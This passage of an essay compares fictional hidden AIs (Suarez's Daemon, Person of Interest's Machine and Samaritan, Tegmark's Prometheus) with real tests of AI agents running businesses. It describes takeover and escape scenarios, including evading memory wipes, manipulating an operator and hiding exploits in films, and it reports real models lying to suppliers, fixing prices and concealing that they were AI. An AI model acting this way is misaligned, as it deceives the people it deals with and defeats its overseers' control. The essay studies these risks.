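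Suarez's Daemon gets into the computer systems of hundreds of companies and takes their funds and computing power. Managers leave it in place because it can destroy their company's data if they try to remove it. Shareholders and customers see a normal business. Unlike the owners in Asimov's story, Suarez's executives may think the demands are terrible, but refusing could ruin them.

This dependence also explains the oddest part of the plot. Detective Peter Sebeck investigates the first murders, and the FBI and the National Security Agency soon know that the Daemon exists. The public doesn't, because the Daemon plants evidence that Sebeck invented it as part of a multimillion-dollar fraud, and Anderson's reporting makes the story convincing. The American government knows that he is innocent but has him tried and executed anyway, since admitting the truth could provoke the Daemon to destroy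 the infected companies. (The Daemon fakes his death and sends him off on a mission.)

The Daemon's victims keep its secret because any company that reports an infection risks destruction. A government that wants to protect the economy also has a reason to call the Daemon a hoax. The victims' silence depends on the threat being credible. If a few companies could safely restore their data from copies the Daemon had never touched, the others would have much less reason to stay quiet.

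In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), the Daemon is no longer well hidden, and its supporters have begun to build their own society, where software enforces the rules. Sebeck's mission is to prove that people deserve to be free of the Daemon.

### A company of typists

*Person of Interest* has two hidden AIs. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine for the American government after the September 11 attacks, to pick out terrorists from surveillance data. He doesn't trust officials with all its information, so it gives them only a person's identity number, and they have to investigate the rest themselves. Finch secretly receives the numbers of people involved in ordinary crimes, which the government ignores, and he hires a former CIA officer, John Reese, to help those people.

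Some government agents don't know where their orders come from. Sameen Shaw kills terrorists on information from an office called Research, and assumes it employs human analysts. When her partner asks too many questions about one case, their superiors have him killed.

Finch also doesn't trust the Machine. He has programmed it to erase its memories every night so that it can't develop in ways he doesn't expect. In the episode "Zero Day" (2013), he discovers that it has been using a company to get round this. The Machine prints out its memories before they disappear, and in the morning the company's employees type them back in, thinking they have a dull data-entry job. Their boss, Ernest Thornhill, exists only on paper, but the employees are real, which makes the company a front rather than a shell.

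Saving data through typists would work only on a small scale. A typist working at 60 words a minute for eight hours enters 28,800 words, or roughly 170 kilobytes. A hundred typists would enter about 17 megabytes a day, which is less than a minute of ordinary high-definition video. The Machine watches a whole country, so it could save its conclusions this way but hardly any of the footage behind them, though the conclusions may be what it most needs to keep. Finch had restricted what the Machine could do inside its computers but hadn't considered that it could hire people.

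The rival AI, Samaritan, works through Decima Technologies, a private firm run by a former British spy named John Greer. Samaritan needs the government's surveillance data, which officials are reluctant to hand over, so Decima has secretly set up Vigilance, a violent group whose members believe they are fighting surveillance. When Vigilance kidnaps several officials and puts them on trial, Decima sets off a bomb and lets the group take the blame. The frightened government gives Samaritan the data. Vigilance's leader learns who founded his movement shortly before Decima's men kill him.

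Samaritan then asks Greer for his commands, and he responds by asking for its commands. American officials think they have bought a tool for finding terrorists, and Samaritan does keep supplying them with names. When Control, the official in charge of the programme, begins to doubt it, Samaritan's agents take her away.

In "Prophets" (2014), Samaritan changes the result of the race for governor of New York, then has the winner killed so that his running mate, its choice from the start, can take over. This is more complicated than making its favourite win outright, but voters and reporters usually look less closely at the second name on a ticket. A pollster becomes suspicious because the result is so far from his forecast. Polls also miss for ordinary reasons, so one bad forecast is weak evidence that an election was stolen, and it would be hard to persuade a court with it.

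The Machine had a chance to prevent this. Before Samaritan gets its data, the Machine directs Finch's team to a congressman whose support Decima needs, and the team realises the Machine wants him dead. Finch refuses, and the Machine doesn't overrule him. Two seasons later, Finch destroys Samaritan with a virus that nearly destroys the Machine as well, and the public never learns that either existed.

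### Violence, ignorance and good intentions

People die in all four works, but the AIs depend on killing to different degrees. The Daemon needs violence to make its threats believable, and Samaritan needs it to obtain its data and remove people who get in its way. GW's filter could in principle work without hurting anyone, although the Patriots use a hostage and a staged battle to test their methods. In *River of Gods*, the AI behind Jivanjee mostly leaves the violence to humans, and a scandal is enough to start it.

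Helpers who don't know who they work for matter most in *Metal Gear Solid 2*, where even the rebels are following a script, and in *Person of Interest*, where both AIs use them. *River of Gods* also relies on such helpers, for the collider and the leaks. Tegmark's Omegas use them on a larger scale by running ordinary businesses whose staff don't know about Prometheus. *Daemon* is the exception, since many of its recruits know they are working for a program and like the terms.

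A hidden ruler benefits when its workers don't know its real aim. The typists can't betray the Machine, and they would probably want more money if they knew what they were typing. But people who don't know the aim can't use their judgement to serve it, so somebody has to plan their work in detail. The Daemon can give Gragg much more freedom because he knows whom he serves, but he might also reveal what he knows. That risk is one reason the Daemon's organisation depends so heavily on fear and reward.

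Only the Machine comes across as clearly benign, largely because it declines to rule. It makes suggestions and accepts people's refusals, even when the consequences are severe. Suarez is more ambivalent about his Daemon. It murders people, yet the sequel gives its followers a fairly attractive society and makes the corporations fighting it look worse. McDonald's AIs want to understand people and get away from them. GW and Samaritan both claim to be saving humanity from its own disorder, much as Calvin believes the Machines are doing, but Kojima and the makers of *Person of Interest* give that argument to the villains.

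## How does Prometheus in Life 3.0 get from a secret computer to a world government?

The Omegas start their companies from nothing, whereas Suarez's Daemon takes over existing ones. Tegmark (2017) gives enough figures for a reader to check parts of the Omegas' plan.

The Omegas work inside a technology company that makes its money from ordinary AI products. Their colleagues see them as dreamers, decades away from general artificial intelligence, and the Omegas encourage this view. They believe that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut them down or steal their code. They go ahead because they expect someone less idealistic to build general AI if they don't.

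### A day of redesign

Prometheus starts out worse than humans at most things, but the Omegas have worked hard to make it good at programming AI systems. They launch it at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, when their families think they are leaving for a company retreat. At first it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but it is so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work almost at once. It finishes its first redesign of itself by ten. Version 5, at two in the afternoon, far exceeds the Omegas' targets, and version 10 is ready to earn money by nightfall.

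This is I. J. Good's loop, completed in about half a day. The Omegas don't add any computers on Friday, so the improvement has to come from better software. Tegmark doesn't describe what Prometheus changes in itself.

### Piecework at 9% an hour

The Omegas make their first money on Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon launched in 2005 where people did small paid tasks such as transcribing a recording or labelling a picture. If a task was done well, nobody could tell whether a person or a program had done it. Prometheus can do about half the types of task and writes a small separate program for each. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon, using thousands of accounts in the names of invented people. Each dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two. The customers pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on more computing.

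Tegmark's growth rates are right. Money that doubles every eight hours doubles three times a day and so becomes eight times larger. It grows by about 9% an hour, because 1.09 to the eighth power is about 2.

By Sunday night the Omegas are making $1 million a day in profit. If they began on Friday evening and reinvested everything, about $18,000 would be enough to start with.

The team behind Prometheus stop at earning about $1 million a day because they are running out of tasks and don't want to attract attention. But the real market for these tasks was probably too small for them to earn that much.

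*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated the size of Mechanical Turk's workforce with a method that ecologists use to count animals. The researchers posted a short survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and tracked how often the same workers returned. If 1,000 people answer in one month, 1,000 in another, and 100 in both, the simplest version of the method puts the population at 10,000. That version underestimates the total when some people are much more likely to answer than others, so the researchers corrected for this. They estimated that there were at least 100,000 workers, of whom a little over 2,000 were active at any moment.

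*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plug-in to record 2,676 volunteers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and the mean was $3.13. Hourly pay looks higher if you leave out the time workers spend searching for tasks or doing work that earns them nothing.

Two thousand people working around the clock put in 48,000 hours a day. The table shows those hours multiplied by four measures of pay from Hara and colleagues.

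| Measure of hourly pay | Pay per hour | Whole market per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per worker divided by average hours per worker | $1.78 | about $85,000 |
| Mean of the workers' hourly wages | $3.13 | about $150,000 |
| Mean for working time, ignoring most unpaid time | $6.19 | about $297,000 |
| What the average customer pays | $11.58 | about $556,000 |

The last row is almost certainly too high, because the customers who pay least post much more of the work. If workers earn $3.13 an hour, the Omegas' daily profit is nearly seven times what all the workers on the site earned together, and Prometheus can do only half the types of task. At that rate, more than 13,000 people would have to be working at every moment for the whole market to reach $1 million a day.

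Both studies have gaps. The estimate of 2,000 active workers is a minimum, and the volunteers with the plug-in may not be typical. Customers might also have posted more work if it had been done faster. Even so, the estimate of active workers would have to be several times too low for Tegmark's figure to be plausible. His figure looks modest only when divided among the more than 500,000 workers Amazon claimed, which comes to $2 each, and most of them were hardly ever working.

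The mistake delays the plan but doesn't ruin it. If the Omegas took half of a $150,000 market, they would need roughly two to four weeks to save $1 million, depending on computing costs, instead of having it by Sunday. Secrecy would be the larger problem, because they would be taking half of everyone's work and the workers compared notes on forums such as Turker Nation.

Nobody can now copy the Omegas' scheme of having an AI do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) quotes Amazon's notice that it would close the site on 30 September 2026. Human workers had already done something similar on a small scale. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* cites a 2023 study that found many of them were using language models.

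### Why the Omegas keep Prometheus offline

After exhausting Mechanical Turk, the Omegas look for something bigger. They consider the stock market, but new rules on derivatives limit what they can do there. Prometheus could hack into companies for inside information, but they decide the profits aren't worth the attention. (The reprint in Nautilus leaves this idea out.) The Omegas also expect to earn more by investing in their own products than in other people's companies.

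Computer games look like the best way to make money. The Omegas think Prometheus could make a hit game in a day with $1 million of computing, and that the game might bring in $250 million in a week. That would multiply their money by about 250 in eight days, roughly doubling it every day. They expect a range of such games to earn $10 billion before long.

A security specialist on the team talks the Omegas out of selling computer games. Prometheus has been rewriting itself, and nobody can be sure what its goals will become. A game is a complicated program that runs on the customer's own computer, and the Omegas couldn't fully understand one that Prometheus had written. Prometheus might use it to spread itself across the internet.

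The Omegas therefore confine Prometheus in two ways. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to one computer they control. The small programs for Mechanical Turk run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For a transcription task, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out. The Omegas then erase everything in the box and reinstall the program, so it can't learn from one task to the next.

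These precautions keep them out of the games market and the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They also refuse to build robot factories that Prometheus could run directly. People therefore have to build whatever Prometheus designs, which is the main reason the takeover lasts years.

Tegmark doesn't make clear how completely Prometheus is confined, though. Prometheus later finds news stories by monitoring the internet in real time, and he doesn't explain how it does this without a connection. The Omegas could copy data into the server room without letting anything out, but they would have to do so for years without a mistake.

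### A film studio with no film-makers

The Omegas choose animated films because they are valuable, need no factory and seem safe to show people. Animation also avoids awkward questions about who the actors are. Prometheus is a poor film-maker at first, but it can watch a two-hour film in about a minute, and after watching a few hundred, it predicts reviews well. On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first film, a fantasy comedy that cost most of the day's $1 million, and some of them cry at the end.

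The website opens the following Friday. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months, when the company is beginning to rival Disney.

At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day means about 204 million paid episodes every day. A hundred million customers would each have to buy two episodes a day and spend about $30 a month, which is a lot for a service meant to be cheaper than its rivals. Growth has also slowed. Going from $10 million to $100 million in two months means doubling about every 18 days, compared with every eight hours on Mechanical Turk. Prometheus can make films as fast as the Omegas can pay for computing, but people still have to hear about them and find time to watch.

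Nobody knows that the Omegas own the company. Its cover story is that it buys most of its films from independent producers, typically start-ups in poorer regions. The Omegas place these suppliers in towns few journalists would visit, such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia. The suppliers have real employees there, but the staff handle only marketing and administration. They tell anyone who asks that the production team is somewhere else and isn't giving interviews.

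Some commentators guess that a powerful AI is making the films. The Omegas respond by hiring spokespeople in Manhattan to repeat the cover story and human screenwriters around the world to work on new series. The screenwriters have never heard of Prometheus. With so many subcontractors, each employee can assume that most of the work happens in another office.

They hide the computers in the same way. Seemingly unrelated companies build solar-powered data centres from Prometheus's blueprints, using parts that anyone can buy. The staff think they are running an ordinary cloud business and know only that somebody elsewhere handles the sales.

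### Inventions from a scientist nobody meets

The Omegas then hire scientists and engineers in several places and give them research reports that Prometheus has written. Each group thinks the reports come from colleagues at another site. Prometheus works out which tools people can learn to build fastest and has them build those first. Within two years the groups are making much better computer hardware than anyone else, and the Omegas keep it for Prometheus.

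The public sees a sudden boom in technology. A South Korean start-up sells a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery at half the mass, and a German company makes a wire that is superconducting (carries current without resistance) at room temperature. Lawyers route ownership through chains of intermediaries, so nobody notices that the Omegas own all the companies. Most of the companies also stay off the stock market. They say this is because shareholders would object to their spending on good causes, but private companies also usually have to publish less about themselves.

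The spending on good causes helps the plan by reducing opposition. Robots from the new firms gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The firms hire many of the displaced workers for community projects, such as looking after the elderly or running schools, so people who might have led protests against the robots now have jobs that depend on them. Local politicians get donations and share the credit for the projects.

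### News that earns trust before it persuades

Within a year of the launch, the media company adds news channels. They carry no advertising, are free to watch and are meant to lose money. Income from the films pays for them, so they can hire the best reporters and cover local stories that other channels can't afford. They also pay members of the public for tips, which helps hide the fact that Prometheus found some of the stories itself.

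In a politically divided country, the Omegas give each side its own channel, and the channels appear to have different owners. Where they can, they buy a channel that people already trust and improve it. Where there is censorship, they do what the government wants at first, and Prometheus advises them which politicians to flatter and which corrupt local ones they can safely expose. Rival networks can't compete with better channels that are free, so more and more of them sell their news channels, usually to fronts for the Omegas.

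The channels don't attempt serious persuasion until about two years after the launch. By then they are the most trusted news sources in the world, mostly because they have reported true stories well. They continue to use many of the same methods, with more stories about the suffering of old enemies and more investigations of people who profit from conflict. Films and documentaries show how a nuclear war could start by accident. Scientific bodies that have received large donations from the new technology companies fund new studies that suggest ways to reduce the danger.

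Prometheus also makes excellent online courses, many of them free. It uses the same skills to arrange videos in sequences, so that each one shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next. To calm a conflict between two countries, the Omegas release a documentary in each that gives a more balanced history of the quarrel. Popular series in each country also begin to include likeable characters from the other.

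The AI behind Jivanjee also works by choosing which true stories people hear, but it aims for a quick scandal, while the Omegas first spend a year or more earning trust. Having a channel on each side helps them because viewers hear the new message from people they already agree with. The delay also makes them harder to catch. A critic who checks the facts will usually find them correct, and would have to compare many channels to see that they are all shifting in the same direction. Tegmark offers no evidence that media can change opinion on this scale.

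### Seven slogans and an Alliance

Commentators notice growing support for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. But they don't see that the slogans are meant to weaken everyone who held power before.

Tax cuts leave governments with less money. Cuts in social services give people a reason to look elsewhere for help, and the socially responsible companies are ready to provide it. Military cuts, free trade and open borders reduce what states can control. Democracy is useful to the Omegas because owning the most trusted news channels gives them more influence over an election than over a dictator's choice of successor. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* calls it ironic that they promote democracy while an unelected group replaces governments.

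Tegmark thinks popularity would be cheap. The poorest half of the world's people had been earning only about 4% of global income, so another 4% would double their income. The animation company couldn't pay for that, because its $36.5 billion a year would come to about $10 each for the poorest half of 7.5 billion people. The technology firms would have to provide most of the money, and they couldn't do so until they dominated their industries.

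Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides in one country after another. Prometheus has chosen and groomed their candidates, though almost nobody knows it. The parties place themselves in the centre, accusing the right of wanting bailouts and the left of wanting high taxes. Their opponents can't agree on a response. The right likes the tax cuts, although these mostly help the new companies. The left dislikes the cuts in services but can't deny that services have improved. Failing industries compete for the little money governments still have.

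The Omegas' companies then set up the Humanitarian Alliance, supposedly to coordinate their community projects. It gives people work instead of just handing out cash, and many become more loyal to it than to their own government. National budgets keep shrinking until the Alliance has more money than all governments combined, and governments are left with little more than nominal authority.

But that authority still includes the right to tax companies, seize their property and send the police, powers that no charity has, however large its budget. Tegmark's answer is that voters are happy and Prometheus has picked the politicians. The last stage of this quiet takeover still depends on some force, because Tegmark needs coups and mass uprisings to deal with the few dictators and others who resist and can't be bought. He covers these in one sentence and never explains how the Omegas win over the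 soldiers a coup usually needs.

### What happens if Prometheus gets out?

Tegmark ends the story without revealing what the Omegas want. He returns to it in the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017) and changes it.

In one version, the chief executive secretly has goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. He uses Prometheus to read every message, and makes everyone wear a bracelet that can paralyse or kill them. In another, armed agents arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus, apparently for the federal government but possibly for a foreign power or a competitor. Tegmark thinks it would be hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance even in 2017. This is a serious problem for the original tale, where the secret lasts for years.

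In the remaining versions, Prometheus escapes, which Tegmark considers highly likely. It wouldn't need to hate the Omegas to want to escape. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being the only adult left on Earth, locked in a cell by five-year-olds who want help to survive. They won't let you out to show them how to grow food, and you have to teach them to read before you can write them instructions. You would probably try to escape even if you wanted only the best for them. If the Omegas told Prometheus to help humanity as fast as possible, their precautions would slow it down.

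Tegmark's most detailed escape scenario begins with Steve, a junior Omega whose wife has died in a traffic accident. Prometheus can tell the operators apart by how they type, and identifies Steve by matching his spelling mistakes with his writing online. One night it shows him a simulation of his wife, built from videos and social media, which it improves by watching how he reacts. The simulation asks him to bring in her old laptop so that she can recover her memories.

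This seems safe because the laptop has no internet connection, but it hasn't had a security update since she died. Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides software on it. Steve takes it home to watch a video she has left him. While he watches, the software gets into a neighbour's wireless network and spreads to computers around the world. From there it attacks the Omegas' own computer, which is secure only against attacks from within.

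The Omegas could have required two people at the terminal and allowed only text. Tegmark replies that Prometheus might be able to win over a whole group, and that it has other ways out. One is through the films, which the Omegas chose because they thought films were safe. A faulty video player can let an oversized piece of data spill into the part of memory that holds the player itself, where the data runs as a program. Prometheus could hide such data in a film and aim it at viewers with very old software, so that the Omegas' checks would miss it, and it would only have to work once.

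In another scenario, Prometheus asks a film viewer for help. A man named Fred notices that the first letters of the film's closing credits spell out a message. The message leads him to a puzzle with cash prizes and then to a program hidden in the film. While Fred plays a game inside the program, the program spreads from his computer and frees Prometheus.

Once free, Prometheus follows much the same plan as the Omegas, but faster. It starts with no money and runs on hacked computers until it has earned its first million on Mechanical Turk, supposedly in a day. Then it makes the games that the Omegas were afraid to sell, which secretly use a fifth of each player's processing power. It hires spokespeople, who don't realise that almost everyone they meet on video calls is a simulation. Prometheus hides itself from its employees, as the Omegas had hidden it from theirs, and also hides that there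 are hardly any other employees.

### Monopoly, bodies and a grain of salt

Tegmark points out a weakness in the Omegas' plan to make money. They earn so much because nobody else has anything like Prometheus. If several companies had programs that could do the tasks on Mechanical Turk, competition would push the price of that work down to almost nothing, and the same goes for films and inventions. The plan therefore works only if AI goes from below human level to far above it in days. If that took decades, rivals would have time to catch up. He says experts disagree about which is more likely and that nobody knows yet.

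He also asks people to read the scenarios "with a grain of salt", since they mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen. He deliberately chose fast and dramatic ones. He thinks they are worth studying even if they aren't the most likely, because people should take precautions against anything they can't show to be extremely unlikely.

Leonardo Impett criticised the book in New Left Review. He calls the opening an "Asimov-esque tale" and complains that Tegmark ignores the practical difficulty of building such a machine, as if the laws of physics were the only limit. He also thinks Tegmark neglects AI systems' role in global capitalism. The point about monopoly partly addresses this criticism, but the tale still has little about the people who would normally get in the way of a fast-growing company, such as bankers, tax inspectors and competition authorities.

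Impett's most specific objection is to how Prometheus learns. Tegmark argues that intelligence needs no body, partly because any general-purpose computer can run any computation. Impett accepts the point about computers but calls it irrelevant. Many researchers doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything in it.

Impett's doubt seems weak for simple office tasks, since workers on Mechanical Turk have used language models that learned mostly from text. It is stronger for the inventions. Tegmark's engineers test what Prometheus sends them, but he says Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, which removes most of the trial and error that makes research slow. To design a superconducting wire that way, Prometheus would need to know how materials behave in conditions that perhaps nobody has tried. Some of that knowledge, like the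 feel of good cotton in Asimov's story, isn't written down anywhere.

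## Could an AI earn money and run companies without being noticed?

In Tegmark's tale, the Omegas easily earn money, keep it, sign contracts and hide who is in charge. In reality these are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others. For example, an AI could be a brilliant trader and still have no right to open a bank account, and a person with a hidden company might have nothing to sell.

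### A vending machine and $500

Much of the evidence on whether an AI can earn money comes from tests with vending machines. *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business. A model gets $500, one machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers online, orders from them by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the season, the weather and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the test ends for a model that can't pay this for more than ten days in a row.

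The best models can now run a simulated vending business well. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so both would have made a good profit after paying for their own computing. Progress has been quick. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from Elon Musk's xAI, finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537.

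Astra multiplied its money by 31 in a year, which is nearly five doublings, while the Omegas' money doubles five times in 40 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because one vending machine can only use so much money. Most businesses have a similar limit, though, as Mechanical Turk did, and the Omegas' growth depends on always finding another business that hasn't reached its limit.

Competition also reduces profits, a very small-scale example of Tegmark's point about monopoly. When Sol shared a location with two other companies' models, its average balance fell by 27%, to $10,530.

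Some of the models cheat. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices its last distributor had charged by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Claude Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against other models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

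Astra made the most money and never lied, so a model can do well without cheating. Cheating would be risky for a company with something to hide, because real suppliers complain and sometimes sue.

### From the office fridge to the high street

AI agents have done worse with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of its Claude model called Claudius. The shop lost money at first. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

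In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from being too generous. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's supervision.

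Claudius remained easy to fool. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but after a report of shoplifting it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later talked a Claudius in their newsroom into giving away all its inventory. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes come from training the models to be helpful. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay, so a human had to approve every purchase.

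In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to proper shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

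Luna, the AI running a San Francisco store, had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below the cost of running the AI, and humans still had to approve its decisions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop while an AI kept a checklist. Luna did dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

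Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, has done no better. Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini, started with $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee explained that Mona forgets old orders once they no longer fit in the text it can consider at once.

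A newer model from OpenAI didn't make the café profitable. In the summer Mona stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were going to waste. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) describes lunchtime customers walking in, finding an empty display and leaving. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in.

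These results probably make AI look worse at earning money than it is. The founders told Observer that they opened the San Francisco shop to find out what Luna can't handle, not to make money from retail. Many people with no experience would also lose money on an expensive lease. A shop is also a bad fit for an AI, which can't see the shelves or hear customers complain.

Still, the newest models also have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of them real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An AI that earned money in secret would need to do better than this, with nobody to correct its mistakes.

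### Who owns what an AI earns?

Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and quotes "Luna, Owner". Luna also claimed to own and operate the shop in an interview with Sherwood News. Neither claim is legally true. Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff, and its people handle the pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

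Only legal persons, such as human beings, companies and states, can own property. An AI system is something a legal person owns or uses, like a van.

An AI can still make deals for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract that binds its user, even if no human looks at it. Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of liability in 2024 by arguing that its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about a refund, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay.

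A program can control cryptocurrency without owning it, because it can store the secret key to a wallet, and anyone with the key can spend what is in the wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. But a chatbot can't sue if its money is stolen, and most landlords and employees want to be paid in ordinary money by somebody they can take to court.

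An AI that wanted a company could therefore use a human owner, but that owner could keep the money. The AI would have no legal claim to it and would have to rely on loyalty, fear or regular payment, as Suarez's Daemon does. The Omegas don't have this problem, because they are people and can own companies themselves.

### A company without members

One legal scholar thinks an AI could run a company without a human owner. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. A limited liability company is more flexible because its owners, called members, can set most of the rules for running it in a private agreement.

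Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that this flexibility could let software control a company that nobody owns. A founder sets up the company as its only member, adopts an agreement that commits the company to do what the software decides, and then leaves. If the company survives without members, it can still own property, make contracts and sue, so the software can do these things through the company without being a legal person itself.

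The doubtful step is the founder's departure. The model statute that Bayern relies on dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. He reads this as a default rule that the founder's agreement can replace. Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He thought courts were unlikely to read these statutes in a way that let software run a company by itself, since the legislators who passed them did not have that in mind. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that the idea would work and found it alarming. States compete for company registration fees, so one state could keep allowing such companies after the others had banned them.

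Scherer seems right that a judge would look for a way out, at least if the company had harmed somebody. A memberless company would also be conspicuous. The American tax service won't issue a tax number until a company names a human responsible for it, and a bank will ask who controls the company. The company can't honestly name a founder who has left in either case.

State legislators have started to rule out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of nature. These laws may not affect Bayern's idea, because in his version only the company is a legal person. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by barring an AI from owning property, holding a financial account, or serving as a company's director or manager. That would block much of what Bayern describes, but it wouldn't stop a human manager from taking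 an AI's advice on everything, which is how Asimov's Machines run their factories.

### Hiring people

AI agents already get people to work for them. Before Andon Market opened, Luna found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the staff. Mona hired through LinkedIn, and Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss!* (2026) reports that the agent filed the café's paperwork for food licensing and tax registration. The agents that ran Andon Labs' earlier vending machines could pay Andon Labs to refill them, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

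People don't always know that they are dealing with an AI. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was one. When an applicant remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna explained that it had no face. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Luna was no more open with suppliers. In a better-known case, a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Researchers helped the model carry out its plan. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

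Both examples partly support the stories about unwitting helpers. A painter who gets clear instructions and prompt payment has little reason to ask who is on the phone. But a company with a lease and a credit card backed Luna, and the painters could have sued that company for their money.

AI-run businesses may also become too ordinary to attract attention. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a service that gives agents email, a phone, a browser and banking so that they can run other people's companies. If thousands of shops had a manager like Luna, a supplier would not find it unusual that a customer was an AI, and it would matter more who owned the shop.

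### How hard is it to find the owner?

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a stranger can get an anonymous company. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, such firms should establish who their client really is, usually from certified identity documents. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity documents.

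Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, where compliance was especially poor. Reminding the firms of the rules made hardly any difference.

The researchers stopped before forming any companies, so some of the lax firms might have asked for documents later. The emails are also more than ten years old. Even so, the experiment fits stories of hidden AIs unusually well, because the firms dealt with invented people they knew only from emails, which an AI agent could also have sent.

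The United States tightened its rules on disclosing company ownership, then largely abandoned the change. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected reports from more than 30 million companies. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. Banks must still ask new corporate customers for their owners' names, so the exemption doesn't make an American company anonymous to its bank, but investigators lost a central list for checking those names.

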